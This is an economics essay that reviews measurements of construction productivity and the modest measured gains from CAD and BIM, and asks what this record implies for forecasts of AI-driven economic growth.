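# What construction's weak productivity gains from digital tools imply for forecasts of AI-driven growth

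## Construction productivity, digital tools and growth forecasts: the background

Construction productivity is the amount of building work an economy gets from the labour and capital it puts into building. In the United States it has been falling for about half a century. Goolsbee and Syverson's *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2022) uses national accounts data to find that value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. *Five Decades of Decline*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, puts the same fall at more than 30 percent.

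Productivity rose in almost every other broad part of the American economy. Between 1950 and 2020 output per worker rose by 290 percent in the economy as a whole and more than ninefold in manufacturing, which, like construction, puts physical objects together. Construction productivity grew faster than the rest of the economy's through the 1950s and well into the 1960s, but by 1970 it had begun to decline. Construction has also lagged in other rich countries, though less severely. Across 29 countries with OECD data for 1996 to 2019, output per construction worker grew by 0.4 percent a year on average, against 1.6 percent for their economies overall, and in 16 of them it shrank.

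Lack of investment does not explain construction's weak productivity. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the value of the industry's capital stock grew 7.8-fold after 1950, slightly more than the 6.5-fold growth for the whole economy. The national accounts record no software or research capital in construction before 1970. The industry then accumulated such capital faster than the economy as a whole, just as its productivity began to fall. But it started from zero, and in 2020 software and research still made up only 4.0 percent of construction's capital, against 7.4 percent elsewhere. In *Digital Concrete*, a study of infrastructure building, Coyle and Msulwa (2025) report that computer hardware and recorded intangibles such as software also grew in British construction, from 6 percent of the industry's capital in 1997 to 14 percent in 2020, while output per hour stayed flat.

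The construction industry bought computers and software for decades while its measured output per worker stagnated or fell. Some writers on artificial intelligence see this as a warning about forecasts of AI-driven growth.

### What the productivity numbers measure

Labour productivity is output, corrected for price changes, per worker or per hour worked. Economists usually measure an industry's output as value added, which is the industry's sales minus the materials and services it buys from others. A builder who sells a house for $500,000 after paying $300,000 for timber, concrete and other firms' work has added $200,000. Using value added avoids counting the timber twice, once at the sawmill and again in the house.

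The correction for price changes needs a deflator, the price index that turns spending in money into a quantity of output. Suppose a firm of five people has value added of $400,000 in one year, or $80,000 each. Ten years later the same five people bring in $600,000. Whether they build more than before depends entirely on what happened to prices in between:

| Price index after ten years (start = 100) | Value added in first-year prices | Per worker | Change in labour productivity |
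|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | $480,000 | $96,000 | up 20% |
| 150 | $400,000 | $80,000 | none |
| 180 | $333,000 | $66,700 | down 17% |

The three rows use the same invoices and differ only in the price index. In construction that index is hard to get right, because hardly any two buildings are alike and a clinic finished today is a different product from one finished in 1975. If today's clinic costs more, some of the extra money paid for better insulation or wiring, and a statistician has to decide how much. Most of the argument over the industry's productivity record concerns this index, but the number of houses built per worker, which needs no deflator, has stagnated too.

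Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists use it because labour productivity can rise simply because a firm bought a crane. To calculate TFP growth, they take the growth of value added and subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of costs. If value added grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and labour accounts for 70 percent of costs, the inputs together grow by 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 percent, which leaves 1.1 percent for TFP. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other numbers. In American construction, both labour productivity and TFP were lower in 2020 than in 1950, even though capital per worker had grown slightly faster than in the economy as a whole.

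### One building, from client to site

An ordinary project shows where software could help. A client who wants a four-storey clinic hires an architect to work out the rooms and layout. A structural engineer sizes the beams and columns. Other engineers, often at separate firms, lay out the ducts, wiring and pipes, each working over the architect's plans. Their work produces the contract documents, the drawings and specifications that legally define what must be built.

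One set of copies then goes to the local permit office, where officials check it against the building code and zoning rules and send objections back to the designers, who revise it. Work cannot normally start without the permit, and inspectors visit during construction. Another set goes to general contractors, the firms that take charge of the site. In the traditional bidding that Coyle and Msulwa describe, the client tends to choose the lowest qualified bidder, and each bidder has already collected fixed-price offers from subcontractors who specialise in trades such as steel, plumbing and roofing. Subcontractors still commonly do 80 percent of a British infrastructure project by value.

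The winning bidders add detail to the drawings before they build. A steel fabricator, for instance, makes its own more detailed set and sends it to the designers for approval. When a foreman finds a pipe where a beam should be, the general contractor passes the question to the architect and the answer back to the foreman. When the project ends, the firms disperse, and the client's next project starts with new bids and probably a different team.

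Fragmentation is the usual word for this arrangement, in which many separate firms divide up a project and regroup for each new one. It creates a coordination cost, the time and money spent making the firms' work fit together, including checking, retyping data and redoing faulty work.

### CAD and BIM

Computer-aided design (CAD) is software for producing drawings. The Computer History Museum's *Computer-Aided Design* traces it to university experiments and collaborations with industry from the 1950s on. For a long time it needed costly terminals or workstations, which kept it out of small offices. That changed in 1982, when the Californian company Autodesk released AutoCAD for the new IBM personal computer. Autodesk's founders said they wanted to move serious CAD from dedicated workstations to the desktop, according to *CAD Pioneers Gave Desktop PCs A Full Range of Electronic Drafting* in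 the trade magazine ENR.

Architects took up CAD over the following decade. In surveys by the American Institute of Architects, the share of firms using it rose from 23 percent in 1986 to 35 percent in 1988, while the share of construction drawings that firms made with it rose from 8 to 16 percent. By the 1991 survey, half of drawings were made with CAD. Firms used it mostly to draft and much less to design. In the museum's words, CAD was at first "simply a better drafting tool". An architect who moved a wall could correct the file and plot a clean sheet, where a draughtsman had once scraped off ink. But the engineers, the permit office and the bidders still received a sheet of lines and read it in the same way as before.

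Building information modelling (BIM) uses a shared three-dimensional model that carries data about each building component. A wall, for example, is an object with a thickness, a material and perhaps a fire rating. The software generates every plan, section and door list from the model, so moving the wall updates them all. Each design firm can build its own model, and someone then combines them and checks for clashes, such as a duct that passes through a beam, before anyone cuts steel. A contractor can also take quantities from the model for an estimate. In principle, the owner inherits the model and uses it to run the building.

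Researchers and software firms had worked on building information modelling (BIM) since the 1970s, and the phrase "building information model" appeared in a 1992 paper. The phrase caught on only after 2002, when Autodesk bought the modelling program Revit and began to promote the term. The British government later required its central departments to adopt a collaborative form of BIM by 2016.

North American surveys show rapid growth in BIM use. McGraw-Hill Construction's *The Business Value of BIM in North America* (2012) puts it at 28 percent of the industry in 2007 and 71 percent in 2012, and Building Design+Construction's *Nearly half of construction industry now using BIM* (2009) reports 49 percent for 2009. However, ENR's *New Research Shows Dramatic Increase in Use of BIM in North America*, reporting on the same series, gives 17 percent for 2007. Autodesk, which sells the BIM software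 Revit, helped produce the 2009 edition. The surveys also count architects, engineers, contractors and owners who say they use BIM on their projects, rather than the projects or hours of work that depend on it, so much of the work could still have relied on flat drawings in 2012.

According to ENR's report, more contractors (74 percent) than architects (70 percent) were using BIM by 2012. CAD had entered the industry through drafting, but BIM also reached general contractors' offices, where people estimate costs and plan the work on site. It reached subcontractors less. Coyle and Msulwa note that subcontractors tend to be less digitised than the contractors who hire them, which dilutes the benefit for the whole supply chain.

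### The inference and the forecasts

Some writers conclude from this history that AI may transform information work yet barely raise total output. Over about forty years, CAD and BIM transformed drawing, checking, estimating and scheduling, which are all information work, but output per worker in construction did not rise. Present-day AI is also mostly a tool for information work. Sceptics make a similar argument about office computers. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) summarises their view that personal computers were spectacular but raised national productivity only modestly, because people applied them to a narrow part of the work.

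A hypothetical example shows both the appeal and the weakness of the argument. Suppose information tasks make up 10 percent of the cost of a building, and software makes them completely free. The building now costs nine-tenths of what it did, so the same inputs yield 11 percent more. Spread over thirty years, this one-time gain is about 0.35 percent a year. Measured output per worker in American construction fell by about 1 percent a year, which would have hidden a gain of this size. The record is therefore consistent with the tools having failed, but equally consistent with their having done all that such tools could do while something unrelated lowered productivity. The difference matters for forecasts of AI's effects because only the first explanation suggests that good tools go to waste.

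Forecasts of AI-driven growth vary widely. Those compiled by the economist Tom Cunningham in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) range from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year, estimated by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to growth of around 30 percent a year in a model from the research group Epoch AI. At 30 percent, a rate economists call explosive growth, the economy would double in under three years, compared with thirty-five years at 2 percent. Most published forecasts are much lower. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year, and experts expected around 4 percent if AI advances rapidly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call 4 to 5 percent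 a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and double digits extremely unlikely. *What will our economic future look like?*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, has scenarios in which US output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. Current data can't yet show which forecasts are right. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has so far been small.

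Karger and colleagues also examined why the experts' long-run forecasts differed. Most of the spread came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Construction may be relevant to the first disagreement, because digital tools did arrive there and forty years of results are available.

How far construction's productivity record should change a growth forecast depends on several questions, and their order matters. The first is whether a faulty deflator produced the measured decline, because if it did, there is nothing to explain. The second is how much CAD and BIM saved, since a tool that saved little is weak evidence about tools that save a lot. If the savings were real, the third is what absorbed them. Possible answers are the handovers between firms, the rules on who pays when a shared model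 contains an error, and the physical work and regulation that software doesn't change. The fourth, a matter of growth arithmetic, is how much one lagging sector slows growth in total output. That result matters for AI only as far as other sectors resemble construction and AI resembles CAD and BIM.

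## Checking whether construction productivity really stagnated

Construction has averaged 4.3 percent of US GDP since 1950 with no long-run trend, as Goolsbee and Syverson point out, so before adjusting for inflation the industry grew about as fast as the rest of the economy. The recorded fall in output per worker therefore comes almost entirely from the industry's price index. If the index is right, builders get less done per worker than they did in 1970, but if it is badly wrong, productivity may not have stagnated.

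Economists have tested the record by using a different price index, counting houses built and hours worked, timing individual tasks, building narrower indexes for particular kinds of building, estimating how much quality improvement the official index misses, and looking at other countries. Nearly all of these checks are limited because nobody can say exactly how much better a new building is than an old one. Their other errors differ, so their agreement is still some evidence.

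### Swapping the price index

From 1950 to 1969, construction prices and the GDP deflator, which covers prices across the whole economy, rose at almost the same rate, 2.40 and 2.42 percent a year. From 1970 on, the GDP deflator rose by 3.37 percent a year and construction prices by 5.47 percent. By 2020, building work was about 2.7 times as expensive relative to prices overall as it had been in 1970.

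Goolsbee and Syverson then recalculated construction productivity with the GDP deflator in place of the industry's own price index. Instead of declining, output per worker grew throughout the period, nearly as fast as in the overall economy. Rough arithmetic gives a similar answer. Measured productivity fell by about 1 percent a year after 1970, and adding back 2.1 points turns that into growth of about 1.1 percent.

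Deflating construction output by the GDP deflator does not show that the construction index is wrong, because the GDP deflator does not measure construction prices. Suppose a painter finishes one room a day for $100 and, thirty years later, still finishes one room a day but charges $250. If prices in general have doubled, dividing the painter's takings by the general index gives $125, an apparent productivity gain of 25 percent, even though the painter's output has not changed. Using the general index assumes that the industry's prices rose in step with other prices, which is especially likely to be false in an industry with lagging productivity. Goolsbee and Syverson note the same limit. The construction index could well be right, but it needs checking because so much depends on it.

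They first examined builders' costs. Prices of purchased materials and services rose about as fast as the GDP deflator. Pay per worker rose 0.14 percentage points a year faster than in the economy as a whole, less than a tenth of the gap to be explained. Profit margins averaged 1.6 percent and widened by less than two percentage points over seventy years. So either builders came to need more labour and materials for each building, or the index increasingly recorded improvements in building quality as price increases.

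Goolsbee and Syverson doubt the quality explanation because better buildings need better materials and more skilled workers, which would have pushed up input prices. But a well-made materials price index also holds quality fixed, which weakens this argument. When a builder switches from single to double glazing, the house improves, but the statistics should record more input at an unchanged price. Goolsbee and Syverson also report that output per unit of materials has fallen since the late 1960s, but that calculation uses the same suspect output index, so it adds little independent support.

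Their argument from timing is stronger. A measurement error can explain the slowdown only if it began to understate productivity growth by more when the slowdown started. Suppose the index had overstated price rises by one percentage point in every year since 1950. True productivity growth would then be one point higher than recorded both before and after 1970, and the slowdown would remain. To remove it, the overstatement would have had to jump in the late 1960s.

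Goolsbee and Syverson looked for evidence that labour was increasingly overcounted after 1970, which would make construction productivity look worse than it was, and found none. Three separate counts of construction workers track one another closely before and after 1970, and all three grew more slowly afterwards, whereas increasing overcounting would have made them grow faster. Unrecorded workers can't explain the stagnation either, since missing hours make productivity look better than it is.

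The timing rule is less useful for forecasting, though, than for explaining the downturn in productivity around 1970. A steady error cannot explain that downturn, but it could explain why productivity looks so flat in the years of CAD and BIM. Those tools spread from the 1980s on, so forecasters need the growth rate since then, and a constant error of one percentage point a year would change that rate a great deal.

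The type of price index is one likely source of consistent error. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, explains that most construction price indexes track the cost of inputs instead of the price of finished buildings. One well-known index prices a fixed basket of 200 hours of labour, about 1.25 tons of structural steel, a little over a ton of cement and 1,088 board feet of timber. If crews learn to do the same job in 150 hours, the basket still contains 200. An economist who deflates with such an index assumes that productivity never changes, so the resulting estimates will show no change even if productivity has risen.

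The economist Steven Allen attributed much of the fall in construction productivity between 1968 and 1978 to poor price indexes for non-residential building and a shift towards labour-intensive house building. Garcia and Molloy, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, think these problems matter less now, because statisticians have replaced many of the old indexes and single-family houses have not kept taking a larger share of construction. In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (2025), they estimate that the remaining error from input-cost indexes is under 0.1 percentage points a year.

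### Counting houses and hours

Productivity in house building can be measured without price indexes, because the Census Bureau counts completed homes. Goolsbee and Syverson divided completions by the number of employees in the industry. American builders completed 2.63 single-family houses a year per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. For flats the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0. Both trended down by very roughly 1 percent a year, about the same as the deflated figures for the whole sector.

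But the average new single-family house grew from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. The floor area built per employee in single-family construction rose by 0.5 percent a year between 1990 and 2020, while labour productivity in the whole economy rose by 2.0 percent a year. For flats, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Even the 0.5 percent may overstate the gain, because a larger house doesn't need a second front door or boiler, so the extra square feet probably take less work to build. On the other hand, floor area doesn't account for better windows or wiring.

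The worker count is as problematic as the house count. An older series, covering 1972 to 2002, shows a steeper drop, from 3.1 homes per employee to 2.1, but its workforce includes people who repair and remodel existing homes. Potter notes that renovation's share of residential construction spending has roughly doubled since 1970 and is now nearly half. Some of the drop therefore comes from workers moving to renovation, which produces no new homes.

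Garcia and Molloy made a similar calculation state by state for 1980 to 2019, dividing the floor area of newly permitted houses by the number of construction employees. Even after they added 0.8 percent a year for unmeasured quality, productivity fell by an average of 0.6 percent a year. Their employee count includes people who build offices and roads, while Goolsbee and Syverson's covers only firms officially classed as house builders, which subcontract much of the work. The number of people who build new houses lies somewhere in between, and no official series measures it separately.

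D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, track the number of homes built per construction worker since 1900, well before the Census series begins in 1968. They find that it was flat until 1940, rose sharply after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. The turn comes at about the same date as in the deflated statistics. Because the count uses no price index, it is much less plausible that a fault in the index starting in the late 1960s explains the turn.

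Labour hours per square foot are an even more direct measure. Potter cites a government study in which 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour to build in 1962 and 82 hours in 1969. Modern estimates are about 86.5 hours.

The modern figure comes from the estimating guides contractors use to price jobs, so a difference of 5 percent could easily reflect a change of method. Houses have also changed. Builders now install more bathrooms and more elaborate mechanical systems, and they add metal ties and anchors so that the frame can resist storms and earthquakes. We can safely say only that the labour needed per square foot has not fallen much in over fifty years, although the quality of houses has improved.

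### Timing individual tasks

Estimating guides such as RSMeans list the hours and cost of thousands of operations, from pouring a footing to hanging a door. Researchers can compare old and new editions to see whether an operation has become quicker. Paul Goodrum and colleagues used several guides to compare 200 tasks between 1976 and 1998. Garcia and Molloy report that productivity rose in most of these tasks, by 31 percent on average, or about 1.2 percent a year. Potter compared 40 tasks in the 1954, 1985 and 2003 editions of RSMeans. He found that crews on average installed material no faster than before, and that the cost of tasks rose roughly in line with consumer prices.

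The two results differ partly because the samples differ. Goodrum compared two hundred tasks to Potter's forty, drew them from more than one publisher and covered a shorter period. His results also varied a great deal from task to task, so an average of forty tasks can easily differ from an average of two hundred. Potter's comparison starts in 1954 and should have captured some of the good years before 1970, which makes his flat result harder to dismiss than Goodrum's. Both rely on published rates, however, and an editor may be slow to change a rate that crews on site have already beaten.

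Goodrum's result can be correct even if a whole building takes as much labour as before. Suppose a house needed 1,000 hours of work in 1976 and every task became 31 percent more productive by 1998. The same tasks would then take 763 hours. If new requirements, such as draught sealing, extra fixings and safety measures, had added 237 hours of work that nobody did in 1976, the total would still be 1,000. Garcia and Molloy prefer to compare finished houses because the guides do not record which tasks a typical house needed in each year.

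Whether the extra 237 hours count as lost productivity depends on what they produced. Draught-proofing gives the occupant a warmer house and lower bills, so a perfect price index would count it as additional output. An index that missed it would wrongly show stagnation. Other new work adds hours but little that a buyer would pay for.

### Narrower indexes for particular buildings

Leo Sveikauskas and colleagues at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US productivity figures, tried to correct the index one type of building at a time. They included only industries with a price index that exactly matched the work. Earlier researchers had often used the index for houses to adjust spending on offices and factories for inflation, because they had nothing better.

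The matched indexes give a better picture than the sector total. Productivity in single-family building grew by about 1.1 percent a year from 1987 to 2016 on a measure that smooths out the housing boom and crash, but by only 0.4 percent a year if one compares just the first and last years. It grew by 3.7 percent a year in apartment construction and, over a single decade, by more than 5 percent a year in industrial building. Productivity in road building was flat.

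These figures can overstate productivity growth because they count only the hours of a builder's own employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) reports that growth is usually lower, often by a wide margin, when subcontractors' hours are included. Growth for apartment buildings drops from 3.7 to 1.9 percent a year, while productivity in road building goes from flat to falling by 2.2 percent a year. A builder who replaces ten carpenters on the payroll with a carpentry firm appears more productive, even though the same ten people may be on site.

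The narrow series can be erratic. Measured productivity in industrial building rose by 45.7 percent in 2023, as output jumped by 49.5 percent and hours by 2.6 percent. Builders did not become that much faster in a year, so the more likely cause is a change in the type of factory being built, or in the share of a project's recorded value that comes from its builders' labour. Productivity in road building, by contrast, fell every year from 2021 to 2024.

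The four industries employ only about 12.5 percent of the sector's workers. The rest includes specialist trade contractors, remodelling and most commercial building, where good indexes are scarcer and repair work may well reduce growth. So Sveikauskas and colleagues' findings make a long absolute decline across all construction harder to believe, but they don't show that the sector as a whole kept up with the economy.

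### How much quality the index could have missed

Garcia and Molloy asked how wrong the official index could be, rather than looking for a perfect one. They concentrated on the index for new single-family houses because statisticians also use it for other kinds of structure, so a fault in it affects nearly half of measured construction output.

The Census Bureau builds this index from the prices and features of new houses. It uses a regression to estimate how much features such as floor area, bathrooms, a garage and the type of heating add to the price, then calculates what a house with a fixed set of features would cost in each period. The index therefore does not count the extra cost of a bigger house as inflation, but it does count the extra cost of better insulation, finer kitchen finishes and more durable materials, because the regression leaves them out.

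Garcia and Molloy's first test used RSMeans, which lets a user specify a house in far more detail than the official index, down to the length and material of the kitchen worktop. They priced eight types of house in 1987 and 2019 and found that costs rose by an average of 3.2 percent a year, the same rate as the official index. If the official index had been inflated because it left out some features, the RSMeans costs should have risen more slowly. The comparison can still miss improvements within a category, such as a tougher laminate.

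Garcia and Molloy also looked for direct evidence that quality had improved. Houses that tax assessors grade as high quality sell for about 18 percent more than others with the same measured features. The grades hardly changed over time, probably because assessors compare a house with its contemporaries. So the researchers made a deliberately extreme assumption, that no new house was high quality in 1987 and every new house was in 2019. Even that would account for only about 0.5 percentage points of growth a year. Homes built in the 2000s and 2010s also used almost 25 percent less energy than homes from the 1970s and 1980s, saving about $740 a year. Over the life of a house, those savings are worth about 7 percent of the structure's value, or 0.23 points a year when spread over three decades.

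The largest estimate came from the economist Emily Oster's method for judging how much unmeasured factors might distort a result. It measures how much the estimated price rise shrinks when the measured features are added to the regression, then extrapolates by assuming that the unmeasured features are equally important. In a national housing survey, this lowers the annual price rise from 3.4 percent to 2.6 percent, a bias of 0.8 percentage points. In sales records from 2000 to 2019, the estimated bias is only 0.2 points. Garcia and Molloy regard 0.8 as a ceiling because the measured features improved greatly (the share of new houses with at least three bathrooms rose from 11 to 35 percent), and they think it unlikely that the unmeasured ones improved even more.

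Extended to the whole sector, the upper estimate of missed quality improvement adds 0.5 percentage points a year to construction productivity growth, and correcting other errors adds another 0.1 points. These corrections raise the 2019 productivity level 21 percent above the published one. Even so, productivity is essentially flat from 1987 to 2019, growing about 0.1 percent a year, while every other major industry averaged at least 1 percent.

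The calculation is weakest for buildings other than houses. Garcia and Molloy had little information about several non-residential indexes, so they assumed these had half the bias of the single-family index. A modern hospital may differ more from a 1987 hospital than a modern house does from a 1987 house. But doubling the whole allowance for quality would still leave construction productivity growing at only about 0.6 percent a year.

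### Where the industry ends

Even a perfect price index would leave out some of the gains from software because of how statisticians draw the boundaries between industries. Coyle and Msulwa show this for British infrastructure (roads, railways, utilities and other civil engineering), which makes up about 19 percent of the country's construction. The national statistics put architects and engineering consultants in a separate industry, and factories that make bridge sections or concrete floor slabs in manufacturing. American statistics likewise put design firms under professional services.

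A contractor might sell a bridge for £10 million, after paying £1 million for engineering design and £5 million for materials and other firms' work. The contractor's value added is £4 million. If software then lets the engineers do the same design in half the hours, they halve their fee, and competition brings the price of the bridge down to £9.5 million, the contractor's value added is still £4 million, produced by the same workers. The bridge is cheaper and the engineers' productivity has doubled, but construction's productivity has not changed.

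Productivity gains from CAD in design offices are therefore counted mainly in an industry other than construction. Drafting was the work that CAD changed most, so the flat construction figures are a poor measure of its effect. The gains would still lower the price of finished buildings, but there is little sign of that. Potter shows that construction costs have nearly always risen at least as fast as consumer prices, for as far back as the data go.

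The boundary can also produce errors in the other direction. Between 1997 and 2018, British infrastructure firms shifted their purchases from materials towards services. Architectural, engineering and technical services rose by 2.7 percentage points as a share of spending and computer services by 1.3 points, while quarry products fell by 4 points. Much design work has moved to countries such as India, Poland and Brazil, reportedly at falling prices, and Coyle and Msulwa suspect that the price index for purchases does not fully capture the change.

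If the statisticians in the bridge example missed the halved design fee, they would see spending on design fall by half, assume the price was unchanged, and conclude that the contractor had bought half as much design. The contractor would then seem to have built the same bridge with fewer purchases, so the engineers' gain would be counted as construction's and make construction look more productive than it is. Prefabrication also makes the figures harder to interpret. When a factory takes over part of the site work, both the hours and the value added move to manufacturing, and the average productivity of the remaining site work can rise or fall depending on which tasks moved.

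Coyle and Msulwa also tried the deflator test on their data. If infrastructure prices had risen only as fast as the British GDP deflator, the recorded volume of work would have grown a little over 11 percent more between 1997 and 2021. That is less than half a percentage point a year, far below the American gap of 2.1 points. The price index matters much less in British infrastructure, where productivity is still flat.

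### Other countries

Construction productivity has also grown slowly outside the United States, which suggests that the stagnation is not just a fault in American statistics. Construction lagged in Goolsbee and Syverson's comparison of 29 countries, and output per worker fell in the European Union's construction sector as a whole. Coyle and Msulwa describe Britain's flat record as relatively good by international standards. They name China and South Africa as countries with rapid growth, but both started from a low base. Potter finds the same pattern in costs, with construction prices in many countries rising at least as fast as general inflation.

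Agreement among the 29 countries is weaker evidence than 29 independent findings would be. Each national statistics office has to judge how much better this year's buildings are than last year's, and all of them may underestimate the improvement in similar ways. If so, the international average understates true growth. But construction output per worker rose in 13 of the 29 countries, so decline is not inevitable in the industry, and the American case is worse than most.

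### The range the evidence allows

Even the headline US figure varies by source. Lesprom Network's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs calculation that construction productivity has fallen by 0.6 percent a year since 1965, while productivity in the whole economy has grown by 1.6 percent a year. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate a fall of about 1 percent a year from 1970 to 2020. The table compares these figures with the other US estimates.

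| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker, official index (Goolsbee and Syverson) | 1970–2020 | about −1.0% | misses quality improvements |
| Labour productivity, Goldman Sachs (Lesprom Network) | since 1965 | −0.6% | misses quality improvements |
| Published sector productivity (Garcia and Molloy) | 1987–2019 | about −0.5% | misses quality improvements |
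| Floor area of flats and houses per hour of labour (Potter) | 1969 to now | about −0.1% | mixed methods; newer homes contain more work |
| Sector productivity with generous corrections (Garcia and Molloy) | 1987–2019 | about 0.1% | guesses for non-residential buildings |
| Floor area per employee, single-family houses (Goolsbee and Syverson) | 1990–2020 | 0.5% | omits many subcontractors |
| Value added per worker, GDP deflator (Goolsbee and Syverson) | 1970–2020 | about 1.1% | assumes construction prices rose like all others |
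| Average of 200 tasks, Goodrum (Garcia and Molloy) | 1976–1998 | about 1.2% | ignores new tasks |

The two figures above 1 percent are poor guides to whole buildings, since one depends on an assumption that settles the question in advance and the other leaves out work that did not exist at the start of the period. The estimated fall of 1 percent a year is not adjusted for quality that the index misses. A reasonable range for the sector's productivity growth since CAD arrived is minus 0.5 to plus 0.5 percent a year, most likely near zero. Over the same decades, labour productivity in the whole economy grew by about 2 percent a year. Construction productivity therefore did stagnate, but it probably did not go through the long, steep decline shown in the official figures.

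The range is one percentage point wide, much larger than the gain of about 0.35 points a year in the earlier example, where software made a building's information work free. We therefore cannot tell from the sector's totals whether CAD and BIM delivered a saving of that size or none. Only evidence from design offices and individual projects can settle that.

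## Measuring what CAD and BIM saved

A tool that speeds up drawing can save no more than the drawing costs. Suppose design accounts for 8 percent of a project's cost and drawing for 40 percent of the cost of design. Drawing is then 3.2 percent of the project's cost, and if CAD halves drawing time, the project costs 1.6 percent less. Spread over thirty years, that saving is about 0.05 percent a year, roughly a fortieth of the rate at which labour productivity grew across the whole economy.

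Real projects give similar shares. PwC's *BIM Level 2 Benefits Measurement* (2018) covers two British public projects. Design took 8.5 percent of the combined cost of design and construction for a London office refurbishment, and 13 percent for a flood barrier upgrade in York. The figure of 40 percent for the share of the design fee spent on construction documents is less certain. It is a rough estimate from *Why software didn't "eat" AEC* (2026), an essay on architecture, engineering and construction by the investment firm Foundamental. That phase includes more than drafting, so halving the whole share is a generous estimate of what CAD saved.

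However, those projects date from long after CAD arrived, and drawing by hand would have cost more. If CAD had halved the cost of drawing in the London project, doing it by hand would have cost an extra £3.40 for every £100, a saving of 3.3 percent.

| Case | Design's share of cost | Saving from halving drawing time | Per year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 8% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
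| London office, halving today's drawing cost | 8.5% | 1.7% | 0.06% |
| York barrier, halving today's drawing cost | 13% | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| London office, if CAD has already halved it | 8.5% | 3.3% | 0.11% |
| York barrier, if CAD has already halved it | 13% | 4.9% | 0.17% |

Steel fabricators and other subcontractors also make their own detailed drawings, which the design fee doesn't cover. If these cost as much as the drawings in the design fee and CAD halved that cost too, the largest saving in the table would rise to about 9 percent, or 0.33 percent a year. An industry whose output per worker grew at the economy's 2 percent a year would have raised it by 81 percent over the same thirty years, so construction could have fallen far behind even if CAD had done everything a drafting tool can do.

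### Where BIM can save more

BIM could save more than CAD because it can prevent mistakes on site, where most of the money is spent. CAD speeds up drafting and the redrawing that follows each change. BIM speeds up redrawing further, but its larger potential savings are in three other jobs.

One use of BIM is finding clashes between trades in the combined model. Moving a duct on screen may take an hour. If nobody notices the clash until the duct is on site, the crew stops and the contractor sends the designers a request for information, a formal question about the documents. Someone then cuts a new duct, and the contractor prices a change order, an amendment to the contract for altered or extra work.

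BIM can also save time on counting quantities. Contractors who receive a set of drawings normally recount every door and every square foot of plasterboard before they bid. With a complete model, the software does the counting, and some researchers have reported that this cuts estimating time by up to 80 percent. Planners can attach dates to the model's components and simulate the job on screen, which makes it easier to see that two crews will need the same floor in the same week.

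Avoiding rework is probably worth the most. *Quantifying the Influence of BIM Adoption* (Gharaibeh, Matarneh and colleagues, 2024) draws on a review of 75 articles, one of which put the cost of design errors at about 7 percent of contract value. If BIM prevented half of that cost, it would save 3.5 percent. Adding the largest CAD saving in the table brings the total to a little over 8 percent, or just under 0.3 percent a year.

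### What the project studies found

Estimates of what BIM saves vary so much that an average would mean little. Gharaibeh and colleagues found estimates that BIM reduces delays by anywhere from 7 to 67 percent and requests for information by 25 to 90 percent. Estimates of the return on investment in BIM range from 16 to 1,654 percent. Gharaibeh and colleagues attribute the variation to inconsistent methods, which many of the studies only partly describe.

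A forecaster can also learn little from a high return on investment, because the sum invested is so small. A contractor who spends $20,000 on modelling a $10 million building and avoids $100,000 of rework earns a return of 400 percent, but the building costs only 0.8 percent less.

Many of the large savings figures come from counting the clashes the software found and pricing each one as if a crew would have built it. One study converted 709 design errors into rework costs and got returns of 22 to 97 percent. Another added up the contract value of the issues BIM helped find or resolve and reached almost 16 percent of the project's direct cost. But experienced foremen notice many clashes before anyone cuts material, and some clashes take ten minutes to fix. The method needs an estimate of how many errors would have reached construction without BIM, which nobody can observe on a finished project.

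Comparing similar projects with and without BIM avoids this problem, though the samples are tiny. *Digitalization in Infrastructure Construction Projects* (Alsofiani, 2024) describes a study of two bridges in Colorado, only one of which used BIM. The researchers concluded that BIM may have cut costs by 5 to 9 percent by reducing change orders and rework. With only two bridges, any difference in ground conditions or in the contractors' skill would look like an effect of BIM. Another study compared six designs for subway extensions in South Korea, three of them by firms that used BIM. Those firms were 2.9 percent more productive and finished about 104 days sooner on average, but firms that had already moved to BIM may also have been better run.

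Barlish compared similar projects within a large industrial setting and, unlike many researchers, counted costs as well as benefits. In the results Gharaibeh and colleagues list from this work, change orders fell by 42 percent and contractors' costs by 5 percent, while design costs rose by 31 percent. The net effect depends on design's share of the total cost. If that share is 8.5 percent, the whole project would cost 1.9 percent less, but if it is 13 percent, the saving would be only 0.3 percent.

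Effects are weaker in larger samples. Kelly and Ilozor (2019, *A quantitative study of the relationship between project performance and BIM use*) collected 13 variables on 93 completed commercial projects in the United States and controlled for other differences between the projects. They found no significant effect of BIM on performance at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At the looser 90 percent level, projects that used BIM during construction overran their schedules by more than the others.

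A sample of 93 projects is still too small to detect the savings that the ceiling allows. If cost overruns typically differ from project to project by 10 percentage points and half the projects used BIM, the two groups' averages would have to differ by more than about 4 points before a researcher could distinguish the gap from chance. A true saving of 2 percent would usually go unnoticed. Kelly and Ilozor's result is therefore evidence against savings of 10 or 20 percent, but it provides little evidence for or against savings of 1 or 2 percent.

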